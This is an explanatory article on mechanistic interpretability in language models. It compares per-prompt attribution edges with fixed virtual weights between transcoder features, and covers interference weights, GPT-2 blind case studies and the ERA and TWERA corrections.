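# Feature attributions on a single prompt and fixed virtual weights between features in language models

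## Two ways to measure how one feature affects another

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out, step by step, how the network arrives at those probabilities. Much of this research now studies features, which are units of computation that are active on only a few tokens and often match something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or a sum that ends in 5. Researchers have two ways to measure how strongly one feature affects another. An attribution edge measures the effect on one particular prompt. A virtual weight is calculated from the two features' own parameters alone, so it stays the same whatever text the model is processing.

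Edges explain a model's answer to one prompt, while virtual weights could provide something like a wiring diagram that also holds for new prompts. But many large virtual weights connect features that are unrelated on real text. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) gave this as their main reason for working on single prompts.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, whose several "heads" copy information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives instead of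 replacing it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies that total by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

An earlier layer writes to the stream through one matrix, and a later layer reads from it through another (researchers use "write" for adding a vector and "read" for taking a linear function of the total). Because layers only add to the stream, what the earlier layer wrote stays there unless some layer in between writes its negative. The product of the two matrices therefore connects the two layers directly, even with dozens of other layers between them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called these products virtual weights. They are not among the model's stored parameters but can be computed from them.

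They also pointed out that the stream must be crowded. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons (its individual hidden units) as the stream has dimensions. So halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and a similar number above get their input from the same stream.

### Features and superposition

Neurons are difficult units to trace because most of them are hard to interpret. A typical neuron in a large language model is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the leading explanation. In this account, a feature is a direction in the vector space, and the more active the feature is, the further the vector extends in that direction. An n-dimensional space can hold at most n directions at right angles to one another, but a network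 can represent more than n features if their directions overlap a little. This arrangement is called superposition.

Their simplest demonstration used five features and a two-dimensional space. When the features were active most of the time, the trained network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network represented four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

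Overlap causes interference. When one feature is active, every feature with an overlapping direction registers as slightly active too. Sparse features reduce this interference because two of them are seldom active at once. Neural networks also contain thresholds that cut small stray signals to zero. The 2022 work used tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and it stated that it was unclear how much would carry over to real ones. But superposition has since become the working assumption behind most methods for finding features.

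### Transcoders

If features are directions, somebody has to find the directions. One tool for this is the transcoder, a wide and sparsely active substitute for an MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The substitute computes

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec}$$

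where x is the input to the MLP and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Row i of $W_{enc}$ is the encoder vector of feature i. Its dot product with x, plus a bias, gives the feature's activation if the result is positive; otherwise the feature is off. Column i of $W_{dec}$ is the decoder vector, the direction that the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output, plus a penalty on the total activation that keeps most features off most of the time.

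The sparse autoencoder, an older tool, also finds features, but it reconstructs the vector at one point in the model, so it doesn't explain the MLP. To trace how a feature before the MLP affects a feature after it, a researcher still has to go through the original neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the result depends on which neurons the prompt activates. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with surnames. If an experiment on one input shows that a feature for Polish surnames matters for some later feature, it doesn't show whether English surnames would work as well, or whether the later feature stays off on some other inputs with Polish surnames. A transcoder replaces the whole MLP, including its nonlinearity, so only addition and a dot product connect the output of one transcoder feature to the input of the next.

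Transcoder features are about as interpretable as those of the older method, sparse autoencoders. In a blind comparison on a model of 410 million parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 random sparse autoencoder features. But transcoder features are units of the substitute and need not be units of the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) rebuilds the decoder vectors of two features that respond to the word "red" from a handful of ordinary neurons, so at least some features are combinations of neurons the model already has.

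Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, changed the design to make explanations shorter. In their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer. Models often amplify the same information through many layers in a row, and using one transcoder per layer then produces a string of near-duplicate features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, all of which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. However, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another in the per-layer version, and if the real model does that too, the CLT misses it.

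The largest CLT trained on an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

### From a replacement model to a graph

Replacing every MLP with its transcoder features produces a replacement model, which is an imperfect copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested theirs on tokens that the 18-layer model predicts correctly but without great confidence, and the two models agreed on the most likely next token in about half of the cases. Errors in one layer feed into the next and grow.

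To explain a prompt, researchers build a local replacement model that is valid only for that prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record the error in the features' reconstruction of the MLP output at each layer and position, each head's attention pattern, and the normalisation denominators. They then add the errors back in as constants and freeze the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values. On this prompt, the local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original. Freezing these values also removes every nonlinearity except the threshold at each feature's input.

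The attribution graph is a diagram of this patched copy. Its nodes are the active features at each token position, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the error constants and the candidate output tokens. Its edges are the effects between them. *Circuit Tracing* gives the example of the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features on the word "Digital" feed features for saying a D, and features on "Analytics" and "Group" feed features for saying an A and a G. These in turn feed a group of "say DAG" features that promote that output. Even a short prompt's graph can have millions of edges. To simplify it, Ameisen and colleagues typically prune nine in ten nodes, which loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained, and then group similar features by hand.

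### The attribution edge

The edge formula falls out of the additive structure. A target feature's input is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream. The stream is a sum, and each active feature has contributed its decoder vector times its activation. So the target's input is also a sum, with one term for each source:

$$e_t \cdot (a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots) = a_1 (d_1 \cdot e_t) + a_2 (d_2 \cdot e_t) + \dots$$

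Here $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector, and $a$ and $d$ are the sources' activations and decoder vectors. Dunefsky and colleagues stressed that each term splits into an activation, which depends on the prompt, and a dot product, which doesn't.

That covers features at the same token position with only the residual stream between them. Attention heads add further routes, and the general formula in *Circuit Tracing* includes them:

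$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^{T} J_{\ell}\, e_t$$

$A_{s \to t}$ is the attribution edge. The sum runs over the layers at which the source feature s writes before the target t reads, since a CLT feature has a decoder vector $d_s^{\ell}$ for each of them. $J_{\ell}$ is the frozen linear map from where the source writes to where the target reads, and it sums over all the routes between them. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the signal unchanged, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies the signal by the head's attention weight on this prompt and by its fixed output-value (OV) matrix.

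The edges into a feature sum exactly to its input, apart from any constant bias. Few attribution methods have this property. But it holds for the local replacement model, and whether the original model works the same way has to be tested by experiment. Ameisen and colleagues ablated the features in the graphs of 20 prompts one at a time and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graphs implied. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way and compared the changes that followed. One layer later, the changes pointed in much the same direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they became less similar over further layers. An edge is therefore decent evidence about nearby layers of the original model, but weaker evidence about long chains.

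### Three kinds of path and one fixed number

On a given prompt, a source feature can influence a target feature in three ways. In a residual-direct path, the source writes to the residual stream and the target reads it there. In an attention-direct path, one or more attention heads carry the source's output, usually to another token position, before the target reads it. In an indirect path, the source changes other features, which then affect the target.

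The attribution edge is the sum of the residual-direct and attention-direct contributions. Indirect influence shows up in the graph as a chain of several edges. The virtual weight covers only the residual-direct path. To get it from the edge formula, keep the one route that stays in the residual stream at every layer. Along that route $J_{\ell}$ does nothing, and what remains is

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

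For an ordinary transcoder, which has one decoder vector per feature, the virtual weight is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector, $V_{st} = d_s \cdot e_t$. For a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the sum of the source's decoder vectors written before the target's layer replaces $d_s$. The same source feature therefore has different effective decoders for targets at different depths. The part of an edge that passes directly through the residual stream is $a_s V_{st}$, where $a_s$ is the source's activation.

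Virtual weights through the residual stream leave out a lot, because the residual stream never moves information between token positions. Attention carries the whole effect in any edge between features at different positions. In the "DAG" example, the features on "Digital" are several tokens before the position where the model has to produce the acronym, so the virtual weight between a "Digital" feature and a "say D" feature contributes nothing to the edge between them.

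In a sense, one can also compute fixed weights for the attention routes. For a single head, the product of the source's decoder, the head's OV matrix and the target's encoder is the same on every prompt, and Elhage and colleagues worked with products of this kind in 2021. But on each prompt the attention pattern multiplies that product by a number between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 for most pairs of tokens. These products are therefore of limited use without an account of where the heads attend. Attribution graphs don't provide one, because they take the attention pattern as given. Ameisen and colleagues show how much this can leave out with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show that the head attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came just before it.

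Normalisation is a smaller complication. Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, to keep the numbers in a manageable range. Elhage and colleagues showed that researchers can fold nearly all of this operation into the neighbouring weights. The exception is division by the vector's overall size, which depends on everything in the stream at that position. Freezing this denominator makes it constant for one prompt, but it still differs between prompts. If a feature's encoder reads the stream after normalisation, the same activation and virtual weight can therefore give a larger edge on one prompt than on another. The final denominator cannot change the ranking of residual-direct edges into one feature at one position, because they all share it, but it can affect comparisons between targets in different layers. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing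 interference weights in a tiny language model*, avoided the problem by training a small model without normalisation, in which every path is a fixed product of matrices.

### An example in two dimensions

Take a residual stream with only two dimensions. A source feature has the decoder vector (1, 0.5), and a target feature in a later layer has the encoder vector (0.8, 0.4). The virtual weight is

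$$V = 1 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1.0$$

On a prompt where the source's activation is 3, the edge is 3 × 1.0 = 3. On a prompt where the source is off, the edge is 0. The virtual weight is 1.0 on both prompts.

Suppose the model also has an attention head whose OV matrix swaps the two coordinates, turning the source's (1, 0.5) into (0.5, 1). The dot product of that with the encoder is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. If the head attends to the source's own position with weight 0.25, the attention route contributes 3 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.6 and the edge grows to 3.6. With an attention weight of 0.75 on another prompt, the edge would be 4.8. If the target is instead at a later position and the head attends back to the source with weight 0.25, the whole edge is 0.6. A normalisation denominator of 2 just before the target's encoder would halve each of these edges, but V is 1.0 in every case.

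Then there is an unrelated feature, with decoder (0.6, −0.2). Say the target is about basketball and this one is about Portuguese verb endings, and no text ever has both active at the same token. The virtual weight between them is

$$V = 0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.4$$

That is two fifths of the real connection's weight, even though these two features never interact. No attribution graph would contain the edge, because a graph includes only features active on its prompt, but the edge would rank second in a list of the target's virtual weights.

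### Why accidental weights are unavoidable

Choosing different numbers would rarely prevent such accidents. In two dimensions, a decoder has a weight of exactly zero into the encoder (0.8, 0.4) only if it lies along the line through the origin and (−0.5, 1). Every feature whose decoder is off that line has a nonzero virtual weight into the target, even if the two features are unrelated. More dimensions give more room, but not enough, because a stream of 4,096 dimensions has space for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and dictionaries have millions of features.

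A reasonable first estimate of the size of the overlaps treats the directions as random. If every vector has length 1 and we rotate the axes so that the target's encoder lies along the first one, the encoder's dot product with any decoder is the decoder's first coordinate. A unit vector's squared coordinates add up to 1, and for a random direction they all have the same average, so each averages 1/d in d dimensions. The typical overlap is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, when d = 4,096. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the full distribution of such angles and makes precise the folklore that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly always almost orthogonal.

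Almost orthogonal is good enough for one pair. With millions of pairs, the extremes start to matter. *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) gives a bound for the largest overlap between one random direction and p fixed ones: when p is large, it will hardly ever be much above

$$\sqrt{1 - p^{-2/(d-1)}}$$

For d = 4,096 and p = 10 million, this comes to about 0.089, five to six times the typical overlap. So even if the directions are random, the top of a feature's list of virtual weights will contain entries much larger than the rest. Real vectors also differ in length, and a long decoder or encoder vector scales up its accidental overlaps as well as its useful ones.

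Trained directions aren't random, and there is reason to expect that training makes the problem worse for anyone reading the weights. Two features that are often active together interfere with each other if they overlap, so there is pressure during training to separate them. There is no such pressure on two features that are never active together, and the weights between those features are the misleading ones.

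Random overlaps between features interfere little with the model's computation because only a few features are active at a time. Suppose 100 features are active, each with an activation of 1 and a random overlap of about 1/64 with a target to which none of them is relevant. The overlaps have mixed signs and partly cancel, so their sum is roughly $\sqrt{100}/64$, or 0.16, which a threshold at the target's input can easily remove. If all 10 million features were active at once, the sum would be around 49, and no threshold could separate it from a genuine signal of 1. Sparsity keeps the model in the first situation, but a full list of virtual weights loses this benefit because it includes every feature, whether or not it is active.

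The CLT of Ameisen and colleagues has 10 million features spread over 17 layers, which form nearly 50 trillion pairs with the source in an earlier layer than the target. A typical token has 88 active features, which form fewer than 4,000 of those pairs, so it uses less than one in ten billion of the virtual weights.

Olah and colleagues describe this as superposition of the weights themselves. Squeezing the features of two layers into a smaller space also squeezes the connections between them. Expanding the connections again, feature by feature, recovers the intended ones mixed with interference weights, which Turner and colleagues define as virtual weights that are either irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Interference weights are real connections, not measurement errors. If an unusual input activated the Portuguese feature and the basketball feature's layer read the result,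 the basketball feature would receive 0.4 for every unit of the Portuguese feature's activation. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that such connections are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to make a network go wrong.

### When does a fixed weight describe something the model does?

Two features coactivate when they are active at the same token position. If they never do, a positive virtual weight between them has no visible effect, so coactivation is the obvious thing to check. Two corrected measures, ERA and TWERA, scale virtual weights by how strongly features are active together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for sparse autoencoders, which features are active together from how those features interact.

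Coactivation can't be the only test, however. If the source in the example had the decoder (−1, −0.5) instead, its virtual weight into the target would be −1.0, and an activation of 3 would lower the target's input by 3. That may be enough to keep the target off whenever the source is on, in which case the two features would never coactivate because of the weight between them. Two features can also fire together thousands of times while the weight between them makes no difference to the output, because other contributions to the target are much larger or because nothing later in the model depends on the target.

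The vectors alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. If the feature with decoder (0.6, −0.2) had been about basketball arenas instead of Portuguese verbs, and had consistently fired alongside the target, its virtual weight would still be 0.4, but the model might well use the connection.

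## A GPT-2 feature identified without reading the text that activates it

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) introduced the split of an attribution edge into an activation and a fixed dot product in a forum post on 30 April, *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*. Their paper on transcoders followed in June. They called the activation the input-dependent factor and the dot product the input-invariant factor. If the dot product describes the model's general behaviour, it should help a researcher work out what a feature responds to without reading any text that activates it. They tried this on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with about 120 million parameters.

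Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, published the same split in May, also for GPT-2 small, under the name "edge invariance". They expected that if the main contributor to a feature is active on a new prompt, the feature will probably be active there too, unless something with a negative weight is also active. That exception matters in one of their examples, a feature that is active inside square brackets. An opening-bracket feature raises its input and a closing-bracket feature lowers it, mostly through one attention head. At a token where an inner pair of brackets had closed but the outer pair was still open, the opening-bracket feature contributed 314 percent of the target's activation. Negative contributions, mainly from the closing bracket, cancelled about two thirds of that contribution.

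### Why the split needs a transcoder

Suppose a researcher trains one sparse autoencoder on the input to an MLP and another on its output. A standard way to measure how an input feature with activation z affects an output feature with activation z′ is to multiply z by a gradient:

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

Here y stands for the MLP's activations. The last factor is the problem, because a neuron's response to a small change depends on the input it already has. Suppose a source feature adds 1 to the input of a simplified neuron that passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones. If the neuron's other inputs add up to −3 on one prompt, it stays off and the source has no effect. If they add up to 2 on another prompt, the full 1 gets through. No single number describes this connection on both prompts, and each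 MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons.

A transcoder has a threshold too, and as Ge and colleagues point out, it has much the same architecture as the MLP it replaces. But its threshold applies to the feature the researcher wants to explain, rather than to thousands of neurons between two features.

The same researchers had first tried using sparse autoencoders. In *Case Studies in Reverse-Engineering Sparse Autoencoder Features by Using MLP Linearization* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and colleagues, 2024), they took the MLP's gradient on one prompt and treated the MLP as linear, which gives a direction in the residual stream that the feature approximately reads from. To test how much this direction depended on the prompt, they computed it for one feature of a two-layer model on 48 examples with weak to strong activation. The average cosine similarity between directions was 0.70 among the 24 strongest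 examples, but only 0.11 between those and the 24 weakest. Averaging over strong examples could therefore give a usable direction for explaining why the feature turns on, but that direction would be unreliable for prompts on which the feature stays off.

The approximation was also misleading in a one-layer model, for a feature that detects the "'t" in words like "don't". In the linearised MLP, attention hardly mattered to this feature. But when the researchers replaced the attention output with the output from a prompt where the feature was off, the feature's activation changed by 1.12.

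Later results suggest that MLPs are often closer to linear than this. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders around single MLPs, with a penalty that favours few connections between the two. In a 410-million-parameter model, they lowered an input feature's activation by 1, when the median activation was 2.5. For 97.7 percent of feature pairs, the gradient predicted the size of the change in the output feature almost exactly. However, they changed one feature at a time and left the rest of the prompt's features as they were, so the slope could still differ between prompts. *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs* reports connections that are closer to fixed weights. In a 70-million-parameter model, a linear function of the features before an MLP predicts many of the features after it well. Those connections were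 fitted to data, though, whereas a transcoder's virtual weights follow directly from its parameters.

### Naming a feature by its tokens

A virtual weight between two features is of little help to someone who doesn't know what either feature stands for. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore also computed what they call de-embeddings. A de-embedding is the dot product of a feature's encoder vector $e_t$ with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary:

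$$W_E^{T}\, e_t$$

where each column of $W_E$ is one token's embedding. The result is a list of about 50,000 scores for GPT-2, one for each token, and each score measures how much the token at the feature's own position would directly add to the feature's input. In effect, it is a virtual weight with a token as its source. Tokens are easier to handle than features here, because a token is either present or absent and has no varying activation to multiply by.

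For one feature in the layer-0 transcoder, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that the feature generally responds to Polish surnames, although "chenko" is a Ukrainian ending and "oglu" a Turkish one.

De-embeddings can reveal tokens that activate a feature but that a search through ordinary text would miss. In their earlier work on autoencoders, the researchers studied a feature whose strongest examples were nearly all an opening parenthesis followed by a quotation mark. A Hindi character, ह, also had one of the highest de-embedding scores, and the feature did activate on a prompt containing it, though less strongly. But the method also produces false leads. The highest-scoring token for the same feature through one attention head was "Illustration", which made no apparent difference in the prompts they tried. The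 linear approximation may have caused this. Candidates from a de-embedding therefore still need checking on real prompts.

### Feature 355

In their main test, which they called a blind case study, Dunefsky and colleagues picked a transcoder feature and tried to say what activates it before seeing the tokens of any prompt. They could compute which features were active on a prompt and how strongly one feature contributed to another, but not how much each token contributed, because that would reveal the token. They could always use information that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as de-embeddings.

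The published example is feature 355 in the layer-8 transcoder. It was chosen because it was the 300th live feature in the dictionary, not because it looked easy. The 100th and 200th live features had already been used for practice without the blind rules.

They listed the positions in a text dataset where the feature was most active, by index only, and chose token 37 of example 5701, where the feature's activation was 11.91. On this hidden prompt they ran a greedy search backwards from feature 355. The search keeps the few features with the largest edges into the target, then finds the largest contributors to each of those and again keeps only the strongest paths. It led to features at token positions 31, 35, 36 and 37.

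At this stage the researchers had a graph of numbered features with no descriptions. They then used fixed information to name them:

| Position | Feature found from the prompt's edges | Fixed information used to name it | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | Layer 0, features 16632 and 9188 | De-embeddings: semicolons | Semicolon |
| 37 | Layer 6, feature 11831 | Largest virtual weights from layer 0: features 16632 and 9188 | Semicolon |
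| 36 | Layer 0, feature 13196 | De-embedding: 1973, 1971, 1967, 1966 | Year |
| 35 | Layer 6, feature 21046 | Largest virtual weights from layer 0: features 16382 and 5468; their de-embeddings are surnames | Surname |
| 31 | Layer 0, feature 10109 | De-embedding: opening parenthesis | Opening parenthesis |

The surname feature's row is the most informative. De-embeddings of the two layer-0 features with the largest virtual weights into this layer-6 feature showed that one responded to Polish surnames ("kowski", "owicz") and the other to English ones ("Burnett", "Hawkins", "Robertson"). On one example prompt, however, the largest edges into the surname feature came from three other layer-0 features, numbers 23899, 16267 and 4328. That prompt's edges alone would have shown only which features contributed to one name, whereas the virtual weights showed that surnames of more than one origin can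 activate the feature.

The edges had narrowed thousands of upstream features to a handful and showed that a parenthesis came first, followed by a surname, a year and a semicolon. Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons inside academic citations, as in "(Smith 1998; Jones 2004)". A second hidden prompt gave a similar graph, which also contained a small contribution from a layer-0 feature whose de-embedding included "Accessed", "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and "Springer", an academic publisher.

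When they then read the text, the strongest examples were semicolons in academic citations, as they had guessed. Weaker examples also included semicolons in other parenthetical phrases, so the guess was right about strong activations but too narrow overall. They suggested that tracing some weakly activating prompts might have revealed this.

The rules hid less of the text than they seem to. A researcher who knows that a semicolon feature is active in layer 0 at position 37 can easily guess the token there. The researchers acknowledged that de-embeddings give some idea of the prompt. Part of the exercise was therefore reconstructing hidden text, and a parenthesis, a surname, a year and a semicolon in that order are easy to recognize as a citation.

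### The other case studies

The paper's appendix covers nine blind case studies, seven of which the researchers did under stricter rules. By their own assessment, five of the nine succeeded, two mostly succeeded and two failed.

The forum post reports that the researchers guessed wrong about a feature that responds to economic statistics before they saw the examples. It also mentions a feature that mostly responds to the word "caught", for which the greedy search missed some of the model's computation. This search keeps only the strongest paths at each step, so it can miss the combined effect of many weak contributors.

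### Comparing years

Dunefsky and colleagues also applied transcoders to a behaviour whose circuit Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already described in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023). When a prompt says that a war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 and stops there, GPT-2 small tends to continue with a two-digit number greater than 32.

Dunefsky and colleagues used 100 prompts about years to study the transcoder features involved. They then used one attention head's OV matrix to rank the fixed connections into such features through that head, and found two-digit numbers among the top entries. The ranking did not use the prompts, so it is independent evidence that these features receive the starting year as input. But this evidence depends on the head attending to that year, which is a fairly safe assumption for 100 prompts of the same form and a much less safe one for arbitrary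 text.

They also compared transcoder features with the MLP's original neurons by removing all but the most important units of each kind and measuring how strongly the model still preferred later years to earlier ones. The features preserved more of this behaviour than the same number of neurons when only a few units were left, but less when more were left. The neurons were bound to do better eventually, because the full set of neurons is the original MLP and the full set of features only approximates it. The result favours features for a short explanation of the circuit. It provides little evidence about virtual weights, since the experiment removed whole units and didn't test the individual connections between them.

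### How much a few cases can support

Five of the nine attempts succeeded, but nine is a small sample. Even if the features were chosen at random, a 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 21 to 86 percent. The researchers also judged their own guesses, mainly against the examples that activated each feature most strongly. This check can miss a broader pattern, as with feature 355. Later work automated descriptions of this kind, which makes much larger samples possible.

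GPT-2 small is also a small, old model, and the transcoders don't reproduce it very closely. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all 12 MLPs with transcoders, the average loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell to about 53 percent of its original value. Keeping the original MLPs in the first and last layers brought the loss down to 4.06. Fixed weights between transcoder features can't account for computation that the transcoders fail to capture.

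A more basic limitation is that the researchers never tested virtual weights alone in the case studies. They looked up weights for features they had already found using the edges on a prompt, and most of those were layer-0 features, which are easy to name from their tokens. In a separate experiment, they checked whether the largest virtual weights belong to the connections that matter most on real text. For one target feature at a time, they ranked the features of an earlier layer by virtual weight and by average edge over a dataset, then compared the two rankings.

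For a target in layer 5 and sources in layer 0, the ten sources with the largest virtual weights included six of the ten with the largest average effects, and the top-50 lists agreed on 44 percent. For a target in layer 8 and sources in layer 2, the top-ten lists shared only three features, and the top-50 lists agreed on 14 percent. Two random lists of ten, drawn from thousands of features, would rarely share even one, so the virtual weights carry information about average effects. But a source can have a large weight and a small average effect because it is seldom active. Ameisen and colleagues later based their correction for virtual weights on this kind of average.

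## A "say a game name" feature and the correction for features that never fire together

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with raw virtual weights using one feature of their 18-layer research model. They labelled it "say a game name" because it raises the probability of next tokens that name a game. "Say X" features like this one are common in late layers, where features have many possible sources. In the largest dictionary for this model, a feature in the last layer could receive input from more than 9 million earlier features.

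Many of the game feature's largest virtual weights, both positive and negative, connected it to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. But the largest weights also connected it to another "say a game name" feature and to one for ultimate frisbee, a team sport.

Ameisen and colleagues attribute a list like this to interference, rather than to a poor dictionary or to fixed weights that mean little. If they are right, the list contains meaningful connections mixed with accidental ones. They describe two ways to tell them apart. One is to study only the features that are active on a narrow kind of prompt, such as addition problems. The other is to use data on which features are active together.

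### How many large weights go unused?

To see whether the game feature was typical, Ameisen and colleagues surveyed 1,000 features of the same model. They sampled equally from each layer, drawing on features that were active on their addition prompts and had survived pruning in the attribution graphs. For every connection into or out of these features, they computed the virtual weight and checked whether the two connected features ever coactivated in about 150 million tokens of the dictionary's training data. They called the weight unused if the two features never coactivated.

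Most weights were small, and in many of the bins for the smallest weights, fewer than one in ten feature pairs ever fired together.

That is not surprising, because sparse features are rarely active on the same token by chance. In the largest dictionary for this model, an average of 88 out of 10 million features are active on a token, so an average feature is active on about one token in 114,000, or roughly 1,300 times in 150 million tokens. If two such features are independent, the expected number of coactivations in the sample is about 0.01. The weight between nearly every unrelated pair would therefore go unused, whatever its value.

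The large positive weights are more informative. Ameisen and colleagues found that a significant proportion of the positive weights were unused even beyond the 99.9999th percentile, where only one weight in a million lies. If big weights existed because the model uses them, nearly all of these should connect features that are sometimes active together. Even this extreme tail contains thousands of weights if the survey used the largest dictionary, because the survey's 1,000 features would then have more than 9 billion connections.

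They say this result suggests interference but is not conclusive, because the sample may have missed the tokens on which a connection matters. If two features coactivate once per 100 million tokens on average, and those occasions are independent, there is a 22 percent chance that a sample of 150 million tokens contains none of them. The same pair would coactivate about 30 times in the roughly 3 billion tokens on which the researchers trained the largest dictionary. An "unused" weight could therefore belong to a rare but real circuit. The surveyed features also all came from arithmetic prompts, so the proportions might differ in a random sample of the dictionary.

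Large negative weights were also often unused, but that is weak evidence of interference, because the weight itself may keep the target feature off.

### Averaging the edge

Checking for coactivation gives a yes or no for each pair. To rank connections, Ameisen and colleagues wanted a number that also reflects how much one feature contributes to the other on real text.

On a single token, the part of the edge that passes directly through the residual stream is $a_s V_{st}$, the source's activation times the virtual weight. When Dunefsky and colleagues derived this product, they assumed that the target was active. That assumption let them ignore the threshold at the target's input. If the target is off, its activation is zero and there is nothing to attribute to any source. So an average over a dataset should count $a_s V_{st}$ on the tokens where the target is active and zero on all the others:

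$$\mathrm{ERA}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[a_t > 0]\; a_s V_{st}\big] = V_{st}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[a_t > 0]\; a_s\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[a_t > 0]$ equals 1 if the target is active and 0 if it isn't, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all tokens in the dataset. Ameisen and colleagues named the result expected residual attribution (ERA). Dunefsky and colleagues had already used this kind of average when they compared rankings.

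The second step works because $V_{st}$ is the same on every token, so it can move outside the average. This also means ERA takes fairly little compute. A researcher can run the dataset through the model once, keep a running total for each pair of features that coactivates, and multiply by the virtual weights at the end. In the largest dictionary, a typical token requires updates to fewer than 4,000 pairs.

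Apart from the normalisation denominators, ERA is an average of edges in attribution graphs. The average is taken over unpruned graphs for every token in the dataset. It includes only edges between features at the same position, and leaves out the part of each edge that passes through attention heads. In practice, researchers prune nodes that have little influence on the model's output. ERA does no such pruning, so it counts a contribution to the target even on tokens where nothing later in the model depends on the target.

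An average also doesn't show how important the connection is on any one prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues had made the same objection to averaging the results of other attribution methods over many inputs. A modest ERA could come from a small contribution on thousands of tokens or a huge contribution on a few.

### Giving strong activations more weight

ERA treats all tokens where the target feature is active alike, whether the activation is barely above zero or at its maximum. Ameisen and colleagues saw this as a problem because small activations are often polysemantic. A "say a game name" feature, for example, might be strongly active only where a game's name is about to come, but weakly active in various unrelated places. ERA would then count the sources that contribute in those unrelated places as driving the feature.

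Their remedy was to weight each token by the target's activation:

$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[a_t\, a_s V_{st}\big]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]} = V_{st}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

This is target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). No indicator is necessary, since tokens with an inactive target have a weight of zero.

Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[a_t]$ turns the sum into a weighted average, so TWERA is the source's typical contribution to the target's input when the target is on. The division doesn't change the ranking of one target's sources, because they all share the same denominator, but it can change the ranking of one source's targets. Suppose a source adds 1 to the input of each of two targets whenever that target is active. If one target is active on a tenth of all tokens and the other on a thousandth, their ERAs are 0.1 and 0.001, but both have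 a TWERA of 1. Unlike TWERA, ERA therefore favours targets that are active more often.

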